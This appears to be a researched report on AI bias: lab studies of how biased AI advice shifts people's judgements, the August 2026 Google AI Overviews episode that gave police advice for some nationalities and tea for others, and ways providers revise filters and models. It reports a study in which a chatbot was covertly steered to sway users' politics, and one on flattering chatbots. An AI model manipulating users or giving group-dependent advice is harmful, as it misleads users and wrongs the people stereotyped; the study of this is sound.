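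The table compares how often the recommendations and the participants' choices favoured white candidates, meaning that they included both white candidates and only one of the other two.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
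| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference when they received neutral recommendations or none. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them so closely that the remaining differences could be due to chance. Participants resisted slightly only when the recommendations were completely biased.

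Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take three of the other four, so the only decision was whom to leave out. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean near-total exclusion. At that level, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and a non-white candidate about 55%. With moderate bias, the chances were about 88% and 63%. Without AI, each of the four had about a 75% chance. The gaps with biased AI are still large for equally qualified people.

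The recommendations were also unusually easy to follow because the four good candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who couldn't choose between them lost nothing by using the AI as a tie-breaker. Participants also saw each level of bias only once, and a single shortlist with two white men on it looks unremarkable. Some participants were not reading carefully and picked the unqualified candidate, which happened in 345 of 2,300 rounds. The researchers discarded those rounds and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

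### What weakened the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs, about 13% more often.

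This is weak evidence for such training. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the type of job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. People's scores on the test also didn't predict their choices. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might work equally well.

Scepticism about the AI helped participants resist bias only when it matched racial stereotypes. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4% when it matched the stereotypes and by 49% when it went against them. These participants may have recognised the stereotypes and discounted the recommendations. But they gave their opinions of the recommendations after making their choices, and the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

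### Bias that grows with practice

In the hiring experiment, participants could see the recommendation while they decided. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a biased system also changes the judgements people make before they see its answer. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

In one experiment, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

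The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When software can't find a reliable pattern in its examples, it can still improve its score by guessing the most common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it labelled every set "sad".

A new group of 50 people gave their own answers, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the classifier. This rose to 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise.

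Part of the difference came from calling the classifier an AI. Participants learned less from the same answers when the researchers presented the classifier as another person, and the last block reached only 55.3%.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a real image generator that produced white men 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed sets of three generated pictures for 1.5 seconds each and chose again. The share choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

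This is rare direct evidence that unbalanced representation affects the people who see it. But guessing someone's job from a photograph is very different from refusing to hire them, and the researchers didn't test how long the change lasted.

In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two influences were equally strong by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

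### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens after people stop receiving help from an AI. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, shown as grids of dark and light squares. For instance, the patient was ill if there were more dark squares than light ones. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most pictures but was always wrong when 40% of the squares were dark.

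The table shows how often people misjudged those pictures in two experiments, each with nearly 200 participants.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after it was switched off. In Experiment 3, their improvement without it was too small to be statistically significant. Practising alone first gave no protection, because the error rate jumped as soon as participants began using the AI. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed errors in its advice.

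The bias also spread to new cases. When a picture had equal numbers of dark and light squares, there was no right answer, and people who had used the AI tended to guess in the direction of its error.

The experiments tested for lasting effects only minutes later, in the same session, so they can't show whether anyone would repeat the error a week later. Judging tissue samples is also very different from judging people. Someone who learns a wrong rule about coloured squares has no prior opinion about them, whereas many recruiters know the stereotypes about race and want to avoid them. Other recruiters already partly believe those stereotypes and might learn a biased rule faster.

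A warning about AI errors can reduce the effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told a third group nothing about accuracy. With the AI present, the groups misjudged the critical pictures 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. After the AI was removed, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but those differences could be due to chance.

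In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the AI's influence on people. But people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. A line under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is therefore worth having, but it can't replace fixing the system.

### Political persuasion and stereotypes

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, chat freely with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the model lean left, lean right or stay neutral. Before and after the chat, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They also played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

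The budgets moved towards the model's politics. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but recognising it made no significant difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected on a few measures.

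How far this applies to stereotypes depends on how the bias works. The left-leaning and right-leaning models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things, such as fairness or security. A stereotype can also work through emphasis, as when a reference letter dwells on a woman's kindness but a man's results. In both cases, the response can be biased even if every sentence is true.

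The differences are larger, though. The researchers had told the models to take a side, even on specific topics, and many participants asked for the model's opinion on their budget. A chatbot that calls a surgeon "he" isn't arguing for anything, and the user has usually asked about something else. The person harmed is also different, since political persuasion changes the user's own views, while a stereotype in a hiring summary harms an applicant who never sees the chat. The experiment supports the claim that a short conversation can shift a decision, but its numbers shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of a stereotype.

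*DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how models in their default configuration influenced people's policy views, with a control group whose chatbot discussed only travel. Researchers could use a similar design to study stereotypes. They would have one group use an ordinary chatbot for a task such as writing references and another use it for something unrelated, then compare the two groups' later decisions.

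### Plainer emails for some writers

Some bias affects the quality of help users get. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) examines whether chatbots respond differently to writing styles that earlier research associates with women or men. On average, women use more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and adjectives like "lovely".

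The researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in both styles. They then sent both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models. All four models were old by late 2026. Requests in the style associated with women generally got replies with shorter words, simpler sentences and a less formal tone. The paper also describes these replies as shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails.

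Adding a man's or woman's name for the sign-off made almost no difference. A test that swaps only names, like OpenAI's test of ChatGPT, would therefore miss this effect.

The models' copying of the user's style probably explains only part of the informality. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. Some of the informality may also have been in the chat around the email, if the measurements included it. In one example from the paper, the request begins "Let's compose an email together", and the reply opens with a friendly offer to help before it gets to the draft.

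The study measures what users receive, not what they or their colleagues then do. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Field telling Human Resources Director, a trade publication, that sending such a text to a colleague is "going to reflect on you". That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask any colleagues. They had an AI compare some of the texts, and it usually rated those generated from the men's style as more authoritative and competent.

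Plainer writing could be an advantage, since busy people often prefer a simple email. A more assertive email would not necessarily help. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* describes a well-documented backlash in which people penalise women who come across as assertive. Settling the question would take another experiment, in which users edit the drafts as they normally would and colleagues rate the results without knowing how the request was worded.

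### How much carries over to real products

All these experiments were short. The one by Wilson and colleagues took each participant about 25 minutes, and none followed anyone through weeks of use. Longer use could make the effect stronger, as it did with the faces, or weaker. A recruiter who sees 200 shortlists might notice that the same group keeps losing out, and eventually learns how some of the people hired performed.

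Participants also had little at stake. A recruiter can face a discrimination claim and has to work with whoever gets the job, so has good reason to read the CVs properly. But a recruiter with hundreds of applications may spend less than a minute on each, roughly what the experiment allowed. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced hiring staff.

The experiments differ most from ordinary use in how often people met bias. In several of them, bias affected a large share of what participants saw, but in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a user's name led to a harmful gender stereotype in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of responses. A user who meets one biased answer a year will learn much less from it than someone who sees the same error ten times in an hour. The findings are therefore most relevant to products that repeatedly make one kind of judgement, such as CV screening, or one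 kind of picture.

### What a provider could measure

A provider can't run a laboratory study for every product, but it can collect signs of what users do with responses.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Users who change "him" to "her" in a draft | Bias that users overlook or agree with, and edits made in another program |
| Acceptance of suggestions | How often users follow recommendations for each group | Whether they were right to follow them |
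| Complaints | Slurs, absurd images and other visible failures | Unequal treatment, and harm to people who never see the response |
| Outcomes by group | Who gets the interview or the loan | The cause of any difference |

Acceptance is the easiest measure to misread, because companies usually treat it as a sign of quality. In the hiring experiment, participants followed biased recommendations about as readily as neutral ones, so a provider that tracked only acceptance would have thought its product was successful. User ratings have the same weakness. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, yet people trusted and preferred these chatbots.

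None of the four measures captures distress. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, people from stereotyped groups reported more distress and lower regard for their own group after working with discriminatory outputs. A user who feels that way may close the chat.

Records of outcomes by group are the most direct measure of harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which covers a large study of hiring algorithms in use, shows that researchers can obtain such records from working systems. But the chatbot's provider often doesn't have them, because the employer makes the decision and the applicant's race may not be on file. Even with complete records, a gap between groups could come from the tool, the recruiters or differences between the applicants.

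A provider and an employer could separate these causes by randomly withholding the tool's recommendations for some applications. Suppose recruiters interview 30% of Black applicants when they work alone and 25% when they see the recommendations. With about 1,250 Black applicants in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. It would need more applicants if a few recruiters make most of the decisions. The test should also include white applicants, since a tool that lowers everyone's chances equally is strict but not biased. It would not require adding bias to the system, and recruiters would still review the applications whose recommendations were withheld.

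## Google's AI Overviews in August 2026: a failure found by users

Google often shows an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages, above its search links. In August 2026, users ran a counterfactual test by hand on this live product. They typed "I'm alone with a…" and finished the sentence with a nationality or religion. Some summaries suggested a chat over tea, while others gave emergency numbers.

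### Six days in August

Google's AI Overviews gave users different advice about being alone with someone depending on where that person was from. A Reddit user posted about the pattern first. Tangermann and Christian (2026) then confirmed it for the magazine Futurism on the afternoon of Thursday 20 August, in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" brought up advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if in danger. A search about an Indian also produced a warning. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026), a newsletter item on Futurism's findings, reports that the advice for a Briton was to offer tea and remark on the weather.

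Google replied to complaints on X the same day. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes Google as agreeing that such results "aren't what they should be" and saying it was working on improvements. Google added that the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group". Hajdari's Euronews report, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, also dates the reply to 20 August but says users began testing the phrase only on 23 August. That is too late, and is instead the date the story took off in France.

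That day, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches on Instagram. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026), an article on the French technology site Next, gives the wording of the summaries. The summary for an Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm but trusting your intuition if you felt unsafe. The summary for an Algerian gave the numbers for calling or texting the police as early as its second sentence. Two days later, Bladi.net's *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) reported the same contrast between a Spaniard and a Moroccan in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

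Drecksler wrote on 23 August that answers to searches about nationalities had become neutral after Futurism contacted Google. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, reported a correction in Brazil on the evening of the 24th. By 26 August, HuffPost could no longer reproduce the original answers, according to Hajdari. The reports are consistent with a repair that reached different searches at different times.

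### Why each answer would pass a filter

The answer about an African contains no slur and attributes no trait to anyone. The part that Futurism quotes doesn't name the group. The advice applies only if the user is in danger, and the answer includes the reminder that being alone with another person is a concern only "if you feel threatened or uncomfortable". Nothing in this text would justify a guard model flagging it, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block advice for someone hiding from a violent partner.

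The friendly answers would pass too. Offering tea to a Briton is mild national stereotyping, but few people would want a filter to block it.

A filter that received both the question and the answer could detect that the user had mentioned a nationality but no threat, and that the answer gave an emergency number anyway. It still couldn't determine whether the warning was appropriate, because a frightened person might type the same words. If everyone who typed "I'm alone with a…" got the same warning, the product would be overcautious but not biased. The unequal treatment shows only when the answer is compared with those for the Briton or the Italian.

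The sentence drew personal advice because AI Overviews had started to treat searches as conversation. An ordinary list of links would not have offered an opinion on the user's company. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" in June and got a summary that responded as if the user were flirting.

### Was it the word "alone"?

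According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. A search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, supports this explanation, because it still produced the warning after the nationality searches had begun returning neutral answers.

But "alone" was in every search, including the ones that led to answers about tea, so the name of the group must also have made a difference, unless the warnings came at random. The safety flag may work like the moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, which gave higher scores to sentences about Muslims. If "alone with" brought a search close to the flag's threshold, "Algerian" could push it over when "Italian" did not. In that case, a measure meant to protect users would have produced the biased advice.

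Repeating four searches several times would help separate the causes: "I'm alone with an Algerian", "I'm with an Algerian", and the same two about an Italian. If the warning appeared mainly for the first search, both "alone" and "Algerian" contributed to it. If it also appeared without "alone", Google's explanation would be incomplete.

### How much a screenshot proves

In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026), an information retrieval researcher, describes reproducing the warning about a Muslim but getting no such warning about a Christian or a Hindu. Other people reported warnings about other religions. Mitra says these reports differ because results almost certainly vary with the place, the time and the user, and because Google may also be choosing at random among several possible answers.

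Random variation alone would produce some damning screenshots. In the test of users' names, OpenAI's researchers corrected for chance by subtracting the pairs that reversed a stereotype. The same correction can't be made with screenshots, because a warning only for the Algerian was shocking, which gave users much more reason to post it than a warning only for the Italian.

Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole episode. Reporters working in English and French found warnings mostly for people from Africa, South Asia and the Arab world, and friendly answers mostly for Europeans. There were exceptions, such as HuffPost's search about a Haitian, which returned a reminder that origin "doesn't change the fact that you are simply with another person". The reports show that some groups got worse answers, but they can't show how often.

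Users could find this fault themselves because the group was named in the question, so they could change one word and compare the answers in ten seconds. To see any difference of the kind OpenAI looked for in its test of names, a user would have needed a second account. People also tried the AI Overviews comparison in more countries and languages than a test team might have considered. As with Gemini's historical images in 2024, the public found the fault after launch, when it had already reached people who were not testing the system.

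### The size of a proper test

A company could have run the same comparison before the users did. The number of searches is:

searches = groups × phrasings × repeats

Testing AI Overviews requires repeating each query, because the answers can vary. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* put one history question to AI Overviews repeatedly, and the answers differed materially 43% of the time. Testing also requires several phrasings, because a fault that appears with "I'm alone with a…" might not appear with "There's a … in my house".

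The table gives two possible tests for an illustrative case in which 10% of answers about most groups include an emergency number. The last column shows how high one group's share would have to be for the test to have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Test | Groups | Phrasings | Repeats | Searches | Answers per group | Detectable share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
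| Quick | 50 | 2 | 5 | 500 | 10 | 70% |
| Thorough | 50 | 10 | 20 | 10,000 | 200 | 20% |

The quick test flags a group if at least 6 of its 10 answers contain an emergency number, and the thorough test flags it if at least 35 of 200 do. With either rule, the chance of wrongly flagging any of the 50 groups is below 5%. These figures are calculated as if every answer were independent, but answers to the same phrasing tend to be similar, so a careful tester would add phrasings before adding repeats. Testing in ten languages would take ten times as many searches.

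Even outsiders could run the quick version. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports on an audit of Google's AI search that involved more than 2,600 searches, over five times as many as the quick version needs. The scoring is also unusually easy, because software only has to look for "911", "17" or "call the police", and nobody has to decide whether a sentence is biased.

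Choosing the phrase to test is much harder, because "I'm alone with a…" is an obvious choice only in hindsight. After AI Overviews gave embarrassing answers in 2024, Google's Liz Reid said there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", as PhoneArena's *Google is putting more restrictions on AI Overviews* reports. She had a point, but Google also has those people's searches. It could take real searches that mention a group, swap in other groups, and compare the meaning of the answers. This would catch differences that no one had thought to look for.

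The general risk was already known. In February 2026, Kayser-Bril tested four downloadable models for geographic prejudice in *Never tell an AI you're from Naples* and suggested that readers might want to emphasize any connection to Stockholm or Amsterdam on their CVs.

### The same sentence in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

French journalists soon tried the sentence on other products. Imperatrice (2026) repeated the experiment with several models and origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, for the news site Numerama. Saliou tested the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for Next. All three answered more favourably about the Western nationalities she tried than about several African ones, to varying degrees.

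All three also presented one group, the "gitans", as dangerous from the start. The French word is close to "Gypsies", and Saliou attributes the result to widespread prejudice against Roma people. The word itself may have contributed, because it presumably appears in more hostile writing than "Roms", the more formal term. Users type both words, so a larger test should include both.

The three chatbots did not get the same prompt. Hajdari notes that only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement. ChatGPT and Claude needed a direct question before they gave a comparable answer. Asking what to do when alone with someone implies that there may be something to do, so the question could prompt more warnings than the statement. The results therefore can't rank the three chatbots, though comparing groups within one chatbot is still fair.

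A chatbot that responds to "I'm alone with an Algerian" by asking what the user needs doesn't have to guess, so it treats the Algerian and the Italian alike. The underlying model may contain the same associations, as the answers to the direct question suggest, but fewer users will see them.

LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the episode to *StereoTales*, which had found harmful associations in models from all three companies.

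### What the repair covered

The new answers varied. HuffPost got generic replies and requests for more context, while Islam Channel found a reassurance that being alone with a Muslim is "completely normal, safe, and no different than being alone with anyone else". The reassurance is kinder than the warning, but six words aren't enough to tell whether the user is safe, and someone who is afraid of a particular man who happens to be Muslim should not be told there is nothing to worry about. It would be better to ask what is going on, whoever the other person is.

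The repair was incomplete. In Russian, the answer about an Uzbek changed from a warning to remarks on hospitality only in late September, according to *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), an article from Life.ru, a news site that receives Russian government funding. On 2 October the site reported that the answer about a Belarusian still mentioned friendliness and humour, while the answer about an Avar advised finding a crowded place or seeking help. Avars are a mostly Muslim people from Dagestan, in southern Russia. Life.ru does not mention how often it repeated the searches, so this is weaker evidence than the August reports, which several outlets confirmed.

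Some repair methods fit the remaining cases better than others. If Google had only stopped AI Overviews from appearing for the phrase, there would have been no new answers to read. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) describes a repair of that kind in January 2026, when Google removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests and left other health searches unchanged. If Google had fixed the safety flag's reaction to "alone", the answer for Virginia Beach should have become neutral along with those for the nationalities. The pattern looks more like a rule or instruction that covered countries and major religions, at first mainly in English. A list of the world's nationalities would not include Avars or people from Virginia Beach.

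That is a guess, and at least one answer has another possible explanation. The new summary about Muslims mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews, so it probably drew on news reports about that controversy. Those reports might have changed the summary even if Google had done nothing. An outsider can't separate the two causes by repeating the famous searches. Searches that use new phrasings, ask about smaller groups or are in less common languages are a better test, because journalists would not have reported on them and a narrow repair would not have changed their results.

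### White doctors and black doctors

Three weeks before the "alone with" searches, Google faced a similar complaint from the political right. Users compared the AI Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor, and found them markedly different. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Katie Miller, a former communications director to the US vice president, called the result "peak woke". Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search" and pointed out that Gemini itself did not give that response.

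The explanation is plausible, because AI Overviews summarise search results, and bad sources have caused bad answers before. Google (2024) traced one absurd answer to a satirical article that was among the few pages on its subject, and others to jokes in discussion forums, such as using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Pages about patients who refuse black doctors are presumably mostly about racism, while pages about patients who look for a black doctor often discuss mistrust and discrimination in medicine. Accurate summaries of these two groups of pages would differ, and part of that difference might be justified.

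Gemini's different answer is only modest evidence, because the chatbot and the search page may also differ in their instructions or their model. Google could settle the matter by giving the model the pages found for one question and asking it the other question. People outside Google can open the links beside each answer and check whether those pages support the answer.

Even if Google's explanation is correct, the company is still responsible for the result, because its software selected the pages and wrote the summary. Search Engine Roundtable also noticed that Google was claiming copyright in its search results at the time, which is hard to reconcile with blaming other people's websites for them.

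Web sources explain the August answers less well. Few pages are likely to have discussed being alone with an Algerian, and Google itself pointed to a safety flag. Saliou also found a similar pattern in Gemini, which Google had presented in July as free of the fault. Gemini can search the web too, so this doesn't rule out web sources, but ChatGPT and Claude also showed the pattern. Removing a bad page might fix the answer about doctors, but Google would probably have to change the safety flag or the model to fix the "alone with" answers.

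## From flagged responses to a changed filter and model

Google seems to have fixed the "alone with" answers by adding a rule about countries and major religions, which would explain why the fix took only days and still didn't cover the Avars. A company that finds biased responses can change its filter's written rules, threshold or classifier, or it can retrain the model that wrote the responses. Changing the filter is quicker, but the model still writes the same biased text before filtering.

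Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a job advert for a nursery, and it responds with "We are looking for a woman with a natural gift for looking after children." A reviewer marks the advert as biased, and the company that runs the chatbot has to decide what to change.

### Rules, thresholds, classifiers and models

The times in this table are rough estimates and leave out the testing that should come before any change.

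| What changes | Time needed | How to undo it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Minutes | Restore the old text | New wording can alter other decisions |
| Threshold | Minutes | Restore the old number | Less missed bias means more false alarms |
| Classifier | Hours to weeks | Reinstall the old version | Needs new labelled examples |
| Model | Days to months | Reinstall the old version | Can change answers on any subject |

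If the filter reads a written policy, as Llama Guard does, someone can add a rule against adverts that ask for one sex without a good reason. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) agrees that changing a filter by editing a sentence is appealing, but argues that such prompts are not stable enough on their own. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in wording can alter decisions about unchanged content. A rule about nursery adverts might also change how the filter treats a story about a midwife.

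*Case as Judge* proposes storing past decisions instead. Software compares a new text with the stored cases, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. The company could store the nursery advert as biased, and a similar advert for a childminder would probably match it. Staff would change the policy by relabelling cases, without rewriting a prompt or retraining anything.

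An edited rule still needs testing on texts other than those that prompted the edit. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents whose developers use one set of examples to find improvements and a separate set to measure them. Whoever proposes a change can't approve it or alter the labels, which makes it harder to get a bad change approved by adjusting the test.

Changing the threshold is simpler still. If the advert scored 0.45 and the filter acts at 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it but also cause more false alarms. If the advert scored 0.05, no sensible threshold would catch it, and the classifier would need new training examples.

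Automation can make retraining a classifier much faster. Ming (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describes a system at the technology company Sangfor that monitors live traffic, writes training examples for the failures it finds and retrains a small guard model. Adapting to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. The threats are new ways around the filter and new kinds of harmful content, both probably easier to label than bias. *LiSA* (2026) points out that user reports are often too sparse for repeated training, and looks for ways to use the few that arrive to improve a fixed filter.

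Retraining the model takes longest and has the widest effects, because the same model also writes code and answers medical questions. The company therefore has to repeat its other tests. If something goes wrong, the company can return to the previous version, but users then lose any other improvements in the new one. Legal duties to retrain, which the next section covers, may also limit the company's choice.

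### How OpenAI improved a classifier with live traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The classifier is now mostly of historical interest, but the paper explains unusually clearly how a company can learn from live traffic. The classifier's hate category included derogatory stereotypes, though probably not friendly ones like the nursery advert's.

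The engineers first drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier. They then used three methods to choose texts for people to label. They picked some at random, so that part of the training data would resemble real traffic, and others because a high score suggested that they were harmful. The rest had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would presumably improve it the most. This kind of selection is called active learning.

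To test active learning, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled texts. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 texts from live traffic and added about 2,000 of them to the training data. They ran the procedure once with active learning and once with random selection. About 62 of every 2,000 texts chosen by active learning were hateful (3.09%), compared with about 3 of every 2,000 chosen at random (0.17%). Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category.

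The auditors also had to check the labels. Overall accuracy is almost useless for this, because if 0.17% of texts are hateful, an annotator who marks everything as harmless will be right about hate 99.83% of the time. For each category, the auditors therefore checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled as harmful, to find false alarms, and 10 that the classifier had rated as probably harmful, to find harmful texts the annotators may have missed.

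The engineers also looked for wrong labels by splitting the training data in half, training a classifier on each half and using it to score the other. If a classifier disagreed with a label, they marked the text as suspect. They audited a random sample of the suspect texts, and if more than 30% of that sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the suspect texts.

These checks make labels more consistent, but they can't correct a prejudice that the annotators and auditors share. Retraining might strengthen that prejudice, because a classifier can amplify a bias in its labels, as happened in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment.

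### Teaching the classifier about group names

An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the text "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another version did the same with "all immigrants." The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase, 17 of them harmful, so the classifier treated the phrase itself as a sign of harmful text.

The researchers looked for such shortcuts by deleting words from training texts for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This reduced the average text from 722 characters to about 16. They judged about 97% of what remained to be unsafe. The other 3% revealed faults, such as punctuation raising the score.

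They then wrote template sentences, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled in either a real group or an object. In the training data, they labeled a sentence calling Latinos selfish as hateful and one calling a black blanket selfish as safe. To get both right, the classifier could no longer react to "selfish" or "black" alone and had to consider the insult and its target together.

The researchers measured the effect with the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts scored 0.417 on hateful content in live traffic. Adding 69,000 of these artificial examples raised the score to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised it to 0.843. The real texts raised the score about twice as much as a similar number of artificial ones, although the order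 of the additions may have influenced this.

Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove the bias completely. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the sexual content score. Only about 5% of the training data was in languages other than English. Proebsting and colleagues later confirmed in an audit that the templates had helped much more with sentences that resembled them than with natural writing.

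### A successor that reads the policy

A classifier trained only on labelled examples learns the policy only indirectly, from the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that receive the policy with each text, as Llama Guard does, but reason about it before deciding. They are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that lets OpenAI update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

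OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use. This takes a lot of computing power, with safety reasoning using up to 16% of the total in some launches. To limit this, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select texts that need closer attention, and it sometimes runs the reasoning check in the background while the user reads.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9 for both models and 79.8 for GPT-5 Thinking on the test set that Markov and colleagues released. On a harder internal test, in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and get all of them right, the larger model succeeded only 46.3% of the time.

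The report also includes BBQ, a test of social bias. The larger model answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly, up from 87% before it was trained as a filter. This shows that its own answers are less biased, but not that it is better at detecting bias in another chatbot's answers.

Models that read a written policy have not replaced trained classifiers. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better, and Sangfor was still retraining its guard model in 2026. A company could use both, adding a written rule about job adverts today and retraining its classifier once it has enough labelled adverts.

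### Training the model on the nursery advert

To stop the chatbot from writing such adverts in the first place, the company could use the flagged response to retrain the model. The simplest method is to train on a corrected answer. The reviewer changes the advert to "We are looking for someone with experience of looking after children", and the training minimises:

loss = −Σ log P(token | request and earlier tokens)

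Here P is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the corrected advert. If the model gives "someone" a probability of 0.2 after "We are looking for", that word adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, the word adds only 0.51. This usually lowers the probability of "a woman", but only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, as nothing in the training data identifies "a woman" as the mistake.

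Training on a pair of answers shows the model what the mistake was. The company keeps the flagged advert as the rejected answer and the corrected one as the preferred answer, then applies the preference formula used to train BiasGuard. This makes the corrected advert more likely relative to the flagged one. The reviewer should change as little as possible when correcting the advert, because if the preferred answers are also consistently shorter, the model may learn to write short adverts instead of fair ones.

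The third method calculates a reward from the classifier's score, so nobody has to write a correction. The model writes several adverts, the classifier scores each for bias, and the reward is 1 minus that score. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training then makes adverts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The scores below are invented.

| What the advert asks for | Bias score | Reward | Difference from average |
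|---|---|---|---|
| "a woman with a natural gift for looking after children" | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "a motherly person who loves children" | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| "someone with experience of looking after children" | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.3 |

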